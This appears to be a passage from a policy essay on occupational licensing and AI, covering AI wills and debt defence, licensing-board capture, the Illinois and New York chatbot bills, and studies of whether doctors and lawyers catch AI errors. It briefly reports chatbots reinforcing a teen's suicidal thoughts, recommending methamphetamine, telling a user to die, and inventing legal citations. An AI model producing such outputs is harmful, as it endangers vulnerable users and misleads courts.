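Their argument applies only weakly to wills. Someone making a will usually has no opponent, and no judge needs to approve it while they are alive. If software can write a sound will for $20, competition should bring the price close to that, and requiring a lawyer to approve each one would add most of the cost. Curl and colleagues accept that the arms race does not apply to estate planning. There is also demand for estate planning, since wills and other end-of-life planning were the most common service in Utah's sandbox for much of its first two years.

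Quality is a harder problem. Mistakes in a will usually come to light after the only person who knew exactly what it should say has died, so customer reviews are nearly useless. The English test suggests that hiring a solicitor does not reliably solve the problem either. A regulator could have experts assess a sample of wills from each program, as the Legal Services Board did for human providers, and publish the failure rates.

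Debt defence involves an opponent and a judge, but the two sides are currently very unequal. Collectors already file lawsuits cheaply and in bulk, while most defendants don't respond. A first response can change the result far more than the tenth motion in a corporate lawsuit, because it may force the collector to prove the debt. The collector can use AI to write a reply, but AI can't supply a genuine contract the collector doesn't have or extend a time limit that has passed. Defendants with a simple, valid defence should therefore benefit even if both sides use AI.

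The shortage of judges is a more serious obstacle. If 800 of every 1,000 defendants default, a court has 200 contested cases to decide. If software persuaded a quarter of the defaulters to respond, the court would have 400. Some of the new respondents would owe the money and only delay paying it. Curl and colleagues report that some courts have already coped with the growth in debt cases by handing them to assistants or lowering their standards of evidence. A defendant with a good case gains much less from responding if nobody reads the response carefully.

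Software also cannot help people who never learn that a debt collector has sued them. Three New Yorkers said in statements in the Upsolve case that this had happened to them. A court could protect such people, and reduce its own caseload, by requiring collectors to submit proof of the debt before it enters any default judgment.

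## Who writes the rules, and do the professions gain from them?

New York can bar Upsolve's volunteers from advising debtors although nobody has measured how often the volunteers' advice would be wrong. A rule can last without such evidence if it benefits a small, organised group and the many people who lose money barely notice. Suppose a state has 2,000 therapists and 3 million other adults, and a rule against AI therapy raises each therapist's income by $3,000 a year and costs each of the other adults $3. The therapists gain $6 million and everyone else loses $9 million, but as with Friedman's barbers and their customers, only the therapists have much reason to lobby.

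Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, model a politician who values support from professional associations and gives weight *w* to the welfare of the whole population. An association will offer support worth up to what its members gain. In the example, members gain 6 (in millions) and total welfare changes by 6 − 9 = −3. The politician therefore adopts the rule if 6 − 3*w* is above zero, or *w* is below 2. Carollo and colleagues have in mind an understanding that associations back legislators who help them, which need not involve bribes.

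In this model, a rule that benefits a profession isn't necessarily bad, because customers will pay more for a service that the rule has improved. The conflict is over how strict the rule should be. People who already do the work tend to favour a stricter standard than is best for the public, and new laws often exempt them from the extra training.

Not all studies have found that a licence raises its holders' pay. *New examination of occupational licensing contradicts decades of research* (2017) describes a Northwestern University study of more than 4.5 million workers in 500 occupations. The study found that licensing neither raised wages nor limited competition.

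### 150 years of licensing laws

Carollo and colleagues tested their model on the dates when American states regulated more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. They scored each occupation on how serious its errors can be and how many decisions its workers make. A state was about 7 percentage points more likely to regulate an occupation whose score was one standard deviation higher. States also tended to regulate riskier work earlier, and lawyers, pharmacists and physicians were among the first. These findings support the view that states license occupations to protect the public, although the score measures how risky the work is, not whether a licence made it safer.

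The professions' own efforts also influenced whether states regulated them. Carollo and colleagues collected the founding dates of 411 state associations in nine occupations. Within five years of an association's founding, its state was about 20 percentage points more likely to regulate the occupation than states without one. The probability had not been rising before the founding. Some associations formed largely to get such a law, as Maryland's nurses reported in 1906, so a founding date partly reflects when practitioners began to want one. Civil engineers were an exception. Their national society at first opposed licensing, and new engineering associations made no difference to regulation. The increase was clear in at least six of the nine occupations, but the six that Carollo and colleagues name do not include physicians or lawyers.

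Before 1940, states were also more likely to regulate an occupation when immigration brought it more competitors. Many of the period's laws required citizenship or knowledge of English. AI systems are a new source of competition, so if the same pattern holds, professions will probably demand more regulation now, whether or not the systems are dangerous.

States rarely repeal these laws. They permanently repealed fewer than 5 percent of the policies in the data, and some of those covered trades that had almost vanished, such as watchmaking. A requirement that makes sense for today's AI systems could therefore remain in force long after the systems stop making the errors that justified it.

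### Who sits on the boards

Legislatures pass licensing laws, but boards usually write the detailed rules and enforce them. Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, examined the statutes behind all 1,790 state licensing boards. By law, 1,515 of them (85 percent) must have a majority of members who practise under the board's own licence. Slivinski (2022), in *Choosing the Gatekeepers*, a report for Pacific Legal Foundation, found that dozens of states require the governor to choose some boards' professional members from a list supplied by the profession's association.

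In practice, professionals have even more control than the statutes require. Allensworth read minutes from more than 80 boards and found that the vacant seats were disproportionately those meant for members of the public. Court reporters had a majority for every decision New Jersey's court reporting board made between 2014 and the time of the research, although the law does not give them one. At some meetings, only two of the six members were present, both court reporters. The minutes show that nobody outside the profession could have blocked the board's decisions, but they don't show that the decisions were bad.

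In 2015, the US Supreme Court limited what such boards may do on their own. Dentists in North Carolina had complained that people without a dental licence were whitening teeth at lower prices. The state's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, sent dozens of letters telling these competitors to stop, and the Federal Trade Commission accused the board of suppressing competition. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*, the Court held that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it.

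By 2017, more than a dozen antitrust suits against boards had followed. The telemedicine company Teladoc challenged a Texas rule that required doctors to meet patients in person before treating them remotely. LegalZoom sued the North Carolina State Bar in 2015, and the two entered a consent judgment the same year.

The ruling could help an AI company if a medical board decided, without state supervision, that a physician must approve every AI prescription. The company would still have to show that the rule unreasonably restrained trade. But the ruling does not apply to laws that a legislature passes, so companies cannot use it to challenge Illinois's ban on AI therapy.

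In a Marketplace radio interview, *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), Allensworth described a Tennessee programmer whose AI start-up was selling schools and hospitals a system that recognised the faces of known sex offenders. The state's board for alarm installers decided that this was close enough to installing alarms to require a licence. The programmer said the months needed to get one effectively shut down the business. This is one side of one case, but it shows how a board can extend an old licensing requirement to new software without any new law.

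Boards also decide which licence holders may keep practising. According to the podcast Freakonomics, Allensworth's book *The Licensing Racket* shows that boards help too many bad practitioners stay in their jobs. If this is true, a valid licence is weaker evidence that a professional is fit to check an AI system's work.

### Who complains about unlicensed legal help

In the mid-1970s, a legal aid office in New Haven had so many divorce cases that it prepared a do-it-yourself kit. Local bar officials threatened to charge the office with unauthorized practice of law, so the office dropped the kit. Deborah Rhode, an intern there, later studied how states enforce their rules against unauthorized practice. In *Protecting the Profession or the Public?*, Rhode and Ricca (2014) report a 2013 survey of enforcement officials in 42 states and Washington, DC.

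In 42 percent of the 31 jurisdictions that could identify the sources of their unauthorized-practice complaints, lawyers made at least half of the complaints. Although 84 percent of the officials considered unauthorized practice a threat to the public, 69 percent could not recall any serious injury in the past year. The ethics counsel of Virginia's state bar acknowledged that the bar had not been able to prove that nonlawyers cause harm by preparing routine documents. The bar nevertheless maintained that companies like LegalZoom were practising law illegally.

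Almost all the injuries that officials did recall involved immigration fraud. Typically, an undocumented immigrant had paid a large sum and received nothing. Yet only 3 of the 103 court decisions that Rhode and Ricca reviewed concerned immigration. Prosecutors may have brought such cases under fraud laws instead, or settled them informally.

But officials' memories are a poor measure of harm. People may not know a document is defective, and undocumented immigrants have good reason to avoid the authorities. A lawyer who complains may be protecting their fees, but may also have seen the damage while repairing it for a client. Enforcement also seems to have become more concerned with harm since a 1979 survey, in which only 2 percent of 1,188 complaints and investigations came from a customer and involved a specific injury.

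### The Illinois therapy law

A profession that competes with AI therapy proposed the Illinois ban. NASW-IL (2025), the state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, described the bill as its own initiative. Representative Bob Morgan and Senator Ram Villivalam sponsored it, and the state licensing department helped develop it. After the governor signed the Act, NASW-IL called it a win for "our profession" as well as for clients.

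The Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025), as Morgan introduced it, would have restricted physicians' use of AI along with other professionals', but legislators later changed the definition to cover other therapy providers "except for a physician". Psychiatrists are physicians, so they apparently don't need a patient's written consent under the Act before an AI system records a session, while psychologists do. An opinion piece on the medical website KevinMD (2025) infers that the state medical society objected to physicians being included. NASW-IL thanked the society for its "crucial support". There is no direct evidence of a bargain between the two groups, though one would explain both the exemption and the support.

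Some supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois, had no obvious financial interest in the bill, and both chambers passed it unanimously. This support may mean that the case for the bill was strong, but the theory of capture would also lead one to expect it, since people who might have used cheap AI therapy have no association to represent them.

The social workers could also point to harm. In an appeal to its members, NASW-IL cited a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after a chatbot reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The IDFPR press release described a therapy chatbot that recommended methamphetamine to a fictional former addict. According to the same release, legislators heard testimony in 2024 that regulators should caution against seeing AI as a cheaper alternative to expert care. That testimony could be a warning about quality, a defence of professional fees,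 or both.

### New York's chatbot bill

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, the sponsor of New York's S7263, presents it as a bill about impersonation. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), she argued that a person who poses as a doctor and gives advice that makes someone ill is criminally liable, and that chatbots should meet the same standard. The bill passed its first committee 6–0, according to StateScoop. The committee approved 11 bills at that meeting, the month after Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits over chatbots, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. In November 2026, S7263 was still with the Rules Committee, according to the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025).

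Professional groups influenced this bill too, though less directly than in Illinois. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the sponsors' memo quotes a newspaper report about warnings from the American Psychological Association. The New York State Bar Association's Committee on AI and Emerging Technologies, in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), backed the bill but objected that it also covered fields such as land surveying and interior design. The committee, which did not speak for the whole association, wanted legislators to start where health, safety or constitutional rights are most at stake, and noted that other states had often begun with mental health. That approach could leave legal advice for later, so the committee's position is hard to explain simply as lawyers protecting their fees.

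The bill's opponents also have a commercial interest. The Consumer Technology Association represents more than 1,200 companies, which would avoid lawsuits if the bill failed, whatever the quality of their chatbots' advice. Its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2026) argues that the bill could stop a chatbot from explaining a lab result or summarising a clause in a lease. It also objects that users could sue without showing actual harm, although the bill lets users sue over their actual losses. The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026) supports a ban on fraudulent impersonation but opposes the bill as drafted, partly because it might restrict how licensed professionals use AI.

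Gonzalez says that professionals could still consult AI and that chatbots could still give general advice if they do not claim to be licensed professionals. But liability under the bill does not depend on a false claim to a licence, so the critics are right about the text on this point. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) also argues that the liability reaches far beyond impersonation. If impersonation is the problem, New York could forbid false claims instead, as Tennessee has done.

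### Expertise and self-interest

The people who know most about therapy or prescribing usually earn their living from it. A psychologist who has treated suicidal patients can see better than most legislators why a chatbot that agrees with everything is dangerous. When Utah's medical licensing board objected to the state's agreement with Doctronic, its members may have wanted to protect physicians' work, but they also knew what can go wrong with a repeat prescription. If legislators ignored everyone with a financial interest, they would hear from very few experts on either side, since AI developers also stand to gain financially.

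But expertise in a profession doesn't guarantee good judgement about who else should be allowed to do its work, as the doctors who wanted to abolish midwifery showed. Allensworth accepts that self-regulation can bring expertise to a board's decisions, but told Marketplace that board members are experts in their profession, not in the consequences of regulation. Professionals' expertise is a good reason for legislators and boards to take their evidence seriously, but a much weaker reason to give them most of the votes.

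### Telling protection from protectionism

Motives are hard to observe, and a self-interested lobby can promote a good law. It is more useful to ask what a rule does.

A protective rule should target the tasks where people get hurt. California's law on insurance denials does this well because it does not restrict approvals. The Illinois law does this only partly. One case NASW-IL cited was a message from Google's Gemini telling a user to die, but Gemini is a general-purpose chatbot, and the Act is aimed at services that offer therapy. Efforts against unauthorized practice of law do poorly if they focus on document companies while most known injuries come from immigration fraud.

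The rule should also let a provider qualify by proving that its service works. Otherwise it protects licence holders even from a system that does the job better than they do. Illinois's ban has no such route, while Rhode Island exempts tools that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared. A later Illinois bill would exempt clinical research at academic medical centres, which would at least let researchers collect the evidence a provider would need.

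Proving safety can take a lot of data because the worst failures are rare. If a therapy chatbot has 10,000 conversations without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Over a million conversations, that would be 300 disasters. A state can reasonably demand a larger trial or keep a professional involved in the meantime, but it should say what evidence would be enough.

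Finally, a rule meant to protect the public should bind professionals who use AI badly. Nevada's does, by requiring clinicians to check any AI-generated session notes. Illinois restricts most therapists but not physicians. S7263 makes the businesses that run chatbots liable, but adds no duty for a lawyer or doctor who passes on a chatbot's mistake. The opinion piece *To protect consumers, regulate AI chatbots* (Politics at NYU) proposes requiring professionals to explain how they use AI, review its output thoroughly and answer to clients if they don't. Existing rules already cover some of this. A California lawyer was fined $10,000 for filing a ChatGPT-drafted document that contained fake quotations.

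## Do professionals catch the AI's mistakes?

The California lawyer who had to pay $10,000 for filing ChatGPT's fake quotations was licensed and had a duty to check the document, but he admitted that he had not read ChatGPT's version before filing it. Since 2025, several experiments have shown doctors AI output with known errors to test whether they notice the mistakes. There is much less evidence about lawyers.

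### How review can add errors

The catch rate measures how often a reviewer corrects an AI system's errors. But a reviewer can also make a wrongful override, which changes a correct output to a wrong one. The wrongful override rate is the share of correct outputs changed this way. The table shows how the two rates combine in 1,000 cases.

| AI errors before review | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors after review |
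|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 5% | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 20 | 50% | 5% | 10 | 49 | 59 |
| 20 | 90% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 51 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.5% | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The first two rows describe the same reviewer. With a weak AI system, the reviewer reduces the errors from 200 to 140. With a much better system, the reviewer increases them from 20 to 59, because there are few errors to fix and the reviewer makes some of the 980 correct outputs wrong. Raising the catch rate to 90 percent barely helps.

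Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. If an AI system is wrong in 2 percent of cases and the reviewer catches half of those errors, review stops helping once the reviewer wrongly overrides about 1 percent of the correct outputs. For a system that is wrong in 20 percent of cases, with the same catch rate, the limit is 12.5 percent. As AI systems improve, reviewers therefore need to override correct outputs less often for review to reduce errors.

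This arithmetic counts all errors equally. A doctor who stops one fatal overdose and makes five adequate prescriptions slightly worse has still done more good than harm. Most of the experiments score answers rather than measure harm to patients, so they can't show whether a doctor's review helps patients overall.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half of them, chosen at random, got the original suggestions. The other half got suggestions to which the researchers had deliberately added errors in three of the six cases.

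The physicians who received sound suggestions scored 84.9 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases and the second group's in 76.1 percent. Only three of the second group's six cases contained errors, so the errors probably lowered scores in those cases by about twice the difference between the groups. If the other three cases were unaffected, the second group's top diagnosis was right in about 62 percent of the cases with errors.

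The physicians didn't have to look at the suggestions, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician, so that result is not quite a catch rate. The trial also had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat, but the physicians were clearly still susceptible to the AI's mistakes.

Doctors seem to be worse at reviewing a finished draft than at solving a case with optional help. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, asked 20 primary care doctors to answer simulated patient messages using AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors missed each error, and only one dealt with all four. On average, the doctors caught about one-third of the errors. They sent 35 to 45 percent of the flawed drafts unedited.

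Twenty doctors is a small sample, and people may take less care when no patient can get hurt, but a doctor with a full inbox at the end of the day has less time than a study volunteer. Careful editing can also cancel the benefit of having a draft. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (Dartmouth, 2026) describes a comparison by Dartmouth researchers of AI drafts with doctors' own replies, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. The drafts often created more editing work than they saved, according to *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (Shryock, 2026). A clinic that buys such software to save time therefore has a reason to hope its doctors edit lightly.

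### When the AI cites its sources

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing those of CORA, an AI system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, and only one physician did worse with CORA.

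This is encouraging evidence for using AI as an adviser, but much less encouraging for using doctors as reviewers. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent, which is better than the physicians did after seeing its answers. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions CORA got wrong (34 percent), and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 it got right (about 10 percent). If they had been the last check on CORA's answers, they would have added 36 more errors than they removed.

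A doctor told to change an AI system's output only for a good reason might override it less often. The questions also included all the information needed to answer them, whereas a doctor who knows the patient may have information the system lacks.

Physicians gave up correct answers far more often when CORA's citations seemed to support its wrong ones. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians who saw no support for CORA's answer in its citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one citation supported CORA kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These are small numbers, and CORA's citations may have looked most convincing on the hardest questions. Still, the result raises a problem for the 21st Century Cures Act's exemption for software that shows doctors the basis for its recommendations, since showing the basis can also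 make a wrong recommendation more persuasive.

Reviewers in practice may do worse than these experiments suggest, because real errors are usually rarer. Half of the cases in Qazi's experiment had flawed suggestions, and CORA was wrong about one time in eight. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. Checking prescriptions is a different task from searching pictures, so the effect may not be the same for reviewers.

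### Google's trial of sign-off

Google ran the experiment closest to an intermediary requirement. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) had an AI system called g-AMIE conduct text interviews with actors playing patients. A second program screened its messages to stop it from giving medical advice. The system then wrote up the case and drafted a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. An experienced primary care physician could read the transcript, edit the draft, and either approve the message or call for a follow-up consultation. Less experienced physicians, and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, handled the same 60 cases under the same rules. The reviewers did not know who had written each draft.

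The reviewers approved the AI system's message, with or without edits, in 93.3 percent of cases. Independent physicians then compared the diagnoses before and after editing. The edits improved the AI system's diagnosis in about 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. The same group of reviewers improved the diagnosis in 12 of the cases written up by the less experienced physicians and 10 of those written up by the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The smaller number of improvements to the AI system's diagnoses is consistent with its drafts being better to start with, which left less to correct.

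Some edits may have been less harmful than their ratings suggest. Reviewers often shortened the system's long notes, for example by cutting its reasons for a diagnosis, and an independent rater might mark down the shorter version even if the patient would have received the same care. Vedadi and colleagues also say the study probably underestimates clinicians, because the workflow was new to them. But the independent physicians approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half of the AI system's cases.

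The reviewers also relied on interviews they had not conducted. Examiners had listed ten warning signs to ask about in each case. The AI system covered 64 percent of them, and the human interviewers covered 40 to 52 percent. A reviewer could request a follow-up, but only after noticing that a question was missing.

Review took about 40 percent less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician who could conduct three consultations an hour could review five. This gain is useful but far smaller than the gain from letting software work alone.

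### Why a doctor and an AI can do worse than the AI alone

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 while they diagnosed written cases. Access did not significantly improve their scores. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 did better than those without it in a later trial on treatment decisions, but they took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

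One explanation was that the doctors did not know how to use a chatbot well. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) therefore gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its diagnoses with theirs and point out disagreements. Clinicians scored 75 percent with conventional resources alone, 85 percent if they saw the AI's analysis first, and 82 percent if they consulted it after giving their own answers. GPT-4 alone averaged 87 percent, which was not significantly different from either group that used it. Better software closed most of the gap that Goh and colleagues had found, but doctors using it still did not measurably outperform the AI alone.

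*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. Humans and AI systems working together usually did better than humans alone but, on average, worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a human tended to lower performance when the AI system was the better of the two, whereas the combination tended to improve on the humans' results when the humans were better. Combining the two worked better for creating things, such as text or images, than for making decisions.

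A reviewer changes the result only by disagreeing with the AI system. If the system is usually right when the two disagree, the reviewer must recognise the exceptions. The dermatology study shows how hard this is. In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and the physicians switched to CORA's answer in 64 percent of them. In another 48, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physicians kept their answer in 65 percent. By keeping their first answers, the physicians therefore missed 61 correct answers and preserved only 31.

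Radiologists make a similar mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, although the system was more accurate than most of the radiologists. They gave its predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement, although both were based on the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it would usually be better to give a case to either the AI system or a radiologist than to both. But radiologists became more accurate when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the system did not have.

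Some physicians conclude that human review will soon harm patients. An essay in the medical journal *JAMA* by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argues that once an AI system is consistently better than doctors at a task, having doctors correct it will probably make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the essay attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Two of the co-authors have a commercial stake, since Neal Khosla runs the health care company Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, as the essay acknowledges.

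The gap between AI systems and doctors has grown since the early trials. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system that queries a simulated patient record and orders tests before making a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases, while physicians correctly diagnosed 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

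Microsoft's study compares the AI system with individual doctors, so the 36 percent does not measure how often doctors would catch the system's mistakes. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may still see at once that a proposed diagnosis doesn't fit the blood test. Microsoft's planned study with a Boston hospital will also compare the system's assessments with those that physicians reach independently.

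### When doctors improve on the AI

Doctors can make good decisions even in cases where an AI system often gives bad advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested 228 American critical care physicians on complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians decided how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. A panel of five experts had already rated every possible choice. Without AI, the physicians chose a treatment the panel had rated best 47.1 percent of the time. Those who saw the AI system's recommendation did so 56.3 percent of the time, although always following it would have led to a top-rated treatment only 31.8 percent of the time.

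Physicians who received the advice did better than unaided physicians, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they did far better than the advice itself. They often treated a poor recommendation as a starting point and chose a similar but better treatment. Several wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient.

The same AI system had looked better than doctors when Sivaraman and colleagues tested it on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. Its advantage disappeared in complicated cases, such as those with abnormal results in several organ systems. An AI system can therefore score well on average but do no better than doctors on the patients for whom a reviewer is most useful.

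AI systems can also catch doctors' mistakes. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians followed medical guidelines 50.5 percent of the time on their own and 70 percent after reviewing an AI system's recommendations. Their mistakes when working alone were mostly omitted tests, treatments or safety checks, and they added few inappropriate ones after seeing the AI's list. People can often recognise that a test is missing as soon as someone mentions it, but nothing in a fluent draft alerts them to a wrong statement.

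### Lawyers and invented citations

Few experiments have studied lawyers checking AI output. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) gave 127 law students legal tasks with and without AI. The students worked faster with AI. Their work contained more invented material when they used OpenAI's o1-preview model than when they worked without AI, but not when they used a tool that looked up real legal sources. The students presumably had less practice at checking than lawyers do.

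Most of the other evidence comes from court decisions. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of cases in which a court found that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that do not exist. It held more than 500 cases by November 2025 and was growing by several a day. In many of these cases, people without a lawyer filed the invented material. But lawyers' share rose from 3 of the 10 cases in 2023 to at least 13 of 23 in one month of 2025, according to a May 2025 count by Business Insider.

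These numbers cannot show how often lawyers catch the AI's mistakes, because the database omits both the invented cases that lawyers delete before filing and the fake citations that nobody notices. Courts receive millions of filings a year, and nobody knows how many were written with AI. The rise in lawyers' share may mean that more lawyers use AI, that they check it less, or that judges and opponents have started looking for fake citations.

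The individual cases are more informative, because an invented citation is about the easiest AI error to catch. A lawyer only has to look up the case. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one New York lawyer did the research with ChatGPT and a colleague signed the brief without checking the citations. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer used AI to write an outline and sent it to lawyers at a second firm, who worked it into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the brief before filing it. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

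These lawyers could have found the errors but didn't check. Adding a second licensed professional did not help, possibly because each assumed the other had checked. Software can confirm that a case exists, which would leave the lawyer to judge whether it supports the argument. That judgment takes legal training, and no database of fake citations measures how well lawyers make it.

### Do reviewers lose their skill?

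A reviewer who could catch an error today might miss it after years of relying on AI. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 percent in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4 percent in the three months after.

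Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a fall of that size within months would be alarming if AI caused it. Critics have pointed out that it may have other causes. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. The study also did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first. If AI helps at all, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too.

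The study measured how well doctors found growths without AI. Nobody has shown that the ability to check an AI system's work declines in the same way, though it would be surprising if the two were unrelated. Students who learn medicine or law with AI from the start may also never acquire the skills that today's reviewers could lose. An intermediary requirement that works well in its first year could then weaken over time, even though every reviewer still holds a valid licence.

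### Which ways of reviewing work better?

Doctors can form their own opinion before they see the AI system's. Doraiswamy and Benioff describe a Duke University test of an AI tool for reading brain scans. The tool helped radiologists find subtle damage but also raised false alarms. The researchers advised radiologists to read the scan carefully first and use the tool as a second opinion.

The evidence for having clinicians answer before they see the AI's analysis is mixed. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. The AI was better than the clinicians, so being swayed by it raised their scores. Answering first is more likely to help when the AI is wrong, because the doctor then has something to compare its answer with. But the doctor has to do the whole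 job before checking the AI's version. That may suit difficult scans, but doing it for more than a small sample of routine renewals would defeat the purpose of automating them.

The AI system should also answer before it sees the doctor's opinion, because an AI that repeats the doctor's guess gives false reassurance. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinicians' diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the clinicians went first, but only 3 percent of the time when the AI went first.

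How software presents its advice also matters. In the sepsis experiment, physicians who saw a single recommendation were the most likely to choose a best treatment. Those who saw several options chose one 47.9 percent of the time, and those who saw a list of treatments to avoid, 42.9 percent. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians from bad advice. The result lends some support to the FDA's decision in January 2026 to be more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation.

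Explanations of the AI's advice have helped professionals catch its mistakes less than hoped. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and pictures showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the AI did not fix this. Citations might work better if a person or another program first confirmed that each source supports the answer.

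A more promising approach is to have reviewers concentrate on the cases where they are likely to improve the result. In the sepsis records, the AI system did worse when similar patients had received widely varying treatments, but no worse when patients were more ill. Software can detect this variation in treatment in advance. A rule that sent the sickest patients to a doctor would therefore have missed the system's weakness. Developers need to find out where their own systems fail so that doctors can review fewer cases and spend more time on each.

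Reviewers could also receive test cases with planted errors. In airport security, software occasionally adds a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a bag and tells the screener whether they spotted it. This keeps errors from becoming so rare that people stop looking for them, and it measures each reviewer's catch rate. Nobody has yet shown that it improves the checking of medical or legal AI, but measuring catch rates this way takes few test cases. Out of 20 planted errors, a reviewer who catches 90 percent would miss about two, and one who did as badly as the doctors in Biro's study would miss about 13.

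## Does a signature make someone answerable?

A doctor who misses 13 of 20 planted errors is a poor safety check, but the doctor's approval may still help an injured patient by providing a person to sue, an insurer that can pay and a licensing board to complain to. On this view, the main benefit of an intermediary requirement is accountability. Defenders of the requirement often add that the threat of a lawsuit will make the professional review the AI system's work carefully.

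### What comes with a licence

A doctor who takes on a patient owes that patient a duty of care. To win a malpractice case, the patient generally must prove that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused an injury. Lawyers also owe their clients loyalty, so they may not secretly help the other side. A software company could take on the same duties by contract, but companies usually disclaim responsibility in their consumer terms of service.

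Malpractice insurance matters because a right to sue is worth little if the other side can't pay. English solicitors' firms must carry at least £2 million of cover. Most American states let lawyers practise without any, although Oregon and Idaho generally require it. A licence therefore doesn't guarantee that a professional can pay a claim. A state could also require an AI company to buy insurance, much as it requires drivers to, without requiring a licensed human.

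A licensing board can suspend or expel a bad practitioner without waiting for a patient to prove damages in court. Allensworth argues that boards often fail to do so, but no board has comparable power over a chatbot.

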